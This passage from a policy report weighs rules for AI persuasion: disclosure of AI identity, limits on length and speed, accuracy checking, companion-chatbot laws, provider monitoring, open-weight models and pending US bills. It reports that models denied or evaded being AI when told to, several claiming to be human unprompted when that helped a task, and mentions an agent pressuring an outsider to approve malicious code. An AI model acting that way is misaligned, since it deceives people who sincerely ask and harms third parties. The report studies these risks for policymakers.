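| None | 75 to 91% |
| A role, such as a bank's customer service agent | 52 to 78% |
| Never to say that it is an AI | 3 to 27% |

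Claude Opus 4.6's disclosure rate fell from close to 90% with no instructions to below 5% with that single sentence. The failures to disclose, which included evasive answers, weren't all lies, but someone who asks a direct question and gets an evasive reply still doesn't know the answer.

Models disclosed that they were AI less often in scenarios involving scams and other deception than in customer service. People were also least likely to ask directly in the deceptive scenarios. On a dating app, for example, asking could offend a real match. Disclosure on request is therefore least effective against deception, where people most need it.

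In *Is This a Bot?*, Wynne found that all eight flagship models tested concealed their identity when the business deploying them told them to. Seven claimed to be human even without that instruction when doing so helped with the task. Companies that deploy models can't assume the models will comply with the law on their own. They could keep a permanent notice on the screen saying that the user is talking to an AI, which works even when the model lies, but a scammer won't do that.

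Developers could train models never to deny being an AI when someone sincerely wants to know, whatever instructions a business gives them. This would interfere with some role-play that users have chosen, and the model would sometimes misjudge whether a question was sincere. These drawbacks seem minor compared with the benefit to a stranger asking about a loan or a relationship.

### Limiting length or speed

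The case for making AI systems write less, or reply more slowly, comes from one experiment, in which Hackenburg and colleagues found that coached debaters could be as persuasive as an AI limited to human message lengths and reply times. A developer could enforce such a limit with a few lines of code, but no legislature appears to have adopted one.

The limit would probably reduce persuasion in political text chats, but it wouldn't restrict how many conversations an AI can hold at once. It might not help with scams either, since the AI in the week-long WhatsApp experiment won people's trust even with short, delayed messages.

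Slowing AI down would disadvantage everyone who uses it for information, since people felt they learned much less from the slowed AI. A 92-second delay before each reply would add about nine minutes to a conversation with six replies. Slower, shorter messages also made the AI seem more human, which works against disclosure rules.

A limit on length alone, applied only to chatbots that campaigns use to win votes, would be less damaging. But the experiment, though it helps explain why AI persuades, is a weak basis for a law. Nobody has tested length separately from speed, so there is no good basis yet for choosing a word limit.

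### Requiring accuracy

Accuracy rules would target false claims without limiting how much information a model gives. A developer could instruct a model to use only accurate claims, train it to do so, or run a second model that checks replies before users see them. The instruction alone made GPT-4o much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. In the British political experiments, the automated fact-checker's scores agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

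These rules would have less effect on persuasion about subjects such as the pension age, where an accurate but one-sided case might persuade just as well. The rules should therefore be judged by whether people hear fewer falsehoods, even if they change their minds as often as before.

Automatic checking also makes mistakes. Suppose an AI makes 37 claims, of which seven are false, and a checker catches 90% of false claims but wrongly flags 10% of true ones. It would flag about six false claims and three true ones, so about a third of its warnings would be wrong. If the checker deleted everything it flagged, users would lose some accurate information, and a biased checker could remove more of it from one side of a debate. Showing a warning with a link to the evidence would do less damage, although it relies on people following the link.

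Sampling a model's answers is more practical for regulators than ruling on each claim. An auditor could test a model on several hundred questions with well-established answers, leave out contested questions, and publish the error rate. This would show whether the model becomes less accurate when told to persuade, without making the auditor a judge of political arguments. Advertising and fraud laws already cover many false statements made to sell something, so the main gap is in politics, where governments have the most to gain from abusing the power to regulate accuracy.

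### Limits on time and attachment

Companion chatbots, which offer friendship or romance, have prompted a different kind of rule. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, requires operators to tell users that they are not talking with a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours in long ones. California's SB 243, in effect since January 2026, requires a notice where a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. Every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Both laws require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that would require a reminder after two hours of continuous use.

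The attachment trials give little reason to expect much from these reminders. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, so a three-hour timer would almost never have gone off. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people became more attached through sessions of five to ten minutes. They knew they were talking with an AI, so they would have learned nothing from a reminder. Timers may still help the minority who chat for hours at a stretch, and they require very few resources.

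Rules about what the chatbot says would fit the evidence better. A regulator could cheaply repeat the farewell test by De Freitas and colleagues by having a simulated user say goodbye a thousand times. It could also prohibit replies that use guilt or ignore the user's decision to leave, and users would lose little of value from that prohibition.

Limiting chatbots' warmth is harder to justify, because in the four-week trial warmth increased attachment without detectable harm to people's emotional health. A ban would deprive lonely adults of warm chatbots without good evidence that it protects them. The case for limits is stronger for children, whom these trials did not include. The requirement to have a procedure for suicide risk doesn't depend on the persuasion research, because reports of companion apps responding dangerously in a crisis are reason enough for it.

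### Monitoring by providers and platforms

Companies that host a model can look for misuse across many accounts, which no individual user can do. OpenAI relies on such investigations now that it handles persuasion outside its framework, and it publishes reports on influence operations it has disrupted. The AI Security Institute's December 2026 review cites reports from the past year of state-linked groups using AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers, extremists using it to expand recruitment, and influence operations using it to produce content quickly in many languages.

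Such examples show who is trying to influence people and how, though the institute cautions that they don't show how effective the influence was. They can help other companies recognise the same methods. Hosts can also close accounts and preserve evidence for the police.

Detection is difficult when each message looks harmless. Content filters missed every romance-scam conversation that Gressel and colleagues tested. Monitoring an account for weeks might reveal one operator befriending dozens of strangers and then recommending the same investment to each. But companies would have to analyse private conversations, including those of people who use chatbots for emotional support.

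Monitoring would also produce many false alarms. An estimated 121 million people use the leading chatbots daily, so a monitor that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of them would raise about 121,000 false alarms a day. Companies can reduce the number by looking for coordinated groups of accounts before anyone reads a conversation, but they may then miss scammers who work alone.

Social media platforms and phone companies may not know which model wrote a message, but they can see that one sender is contacting thousands of people. Since finding an audience is the main constraint on AI campaigns, rules for paid adverts and bulk texts could be more useful than rules about what the messages argue. A platform could require senders to identify themselves, whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

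Provider monitoring is poorly suited to catching a company that slants its own model, because the company is unlikely to report itself. Outside auditors could test for slant by asking the model to argue each side of the same questions and comparing the quality of the two cases. They wouldn't need to see any user's conversations.

### Models that anyone can download

Most of these safeguards weaken or disappear once a developer releases a model's weights. Someone running the model on their own computer can remove its instructions, train away its refusals and switch off any fact-checker, and no provider sees the conversations. A reward model can make even a small, freely available model highly persuasive, so the problem isn't limited to people with very powerful computers.

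Testing before release still helps, because after release the developer can no longer keep the weights private. The test would have to include attempts to make the model more persuasive through further training, since other people can do the same later. Even Google's framework lets the company release the weights of a model at the critical level if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. The framework recommends only moderate security for such a model, on the grounds that the harm would develop relatively slowly and that society could defend itself.

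The first of those grounds fits the evidence that persuasion needs an audience and usually fades. The second is doubtful, because people seem poor at noticing an AI's false claims, and labelling messages as AI-generated barely changes their effect. Institutions can probably protect people better, for example when banks delay suspicious payments and platforms limit mass messaging.

Laws that govern the person using the AI still apply when the weights are public. A campaign that uses a downloaded model to deceive Californian voters about its bots breaks the BOT Act just as it would with a hosted one. But finding the campaign is difficult, especially if it operates from abroad.

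In early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals on frontier AI before it. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) covers Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. These powers aren't specific to persuasion, so their effect on it would depend on whether the regulator tested models for manipulation, as Google does, or left it to company policy, as OpenAI does.

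The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That might cover an AI agent that pressures an outsider to approve malicious code, but is less likely to cover a campaign that intentionally uses a chatbot to mislead voters. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so California could keep its rules on bots and companion chatbots.
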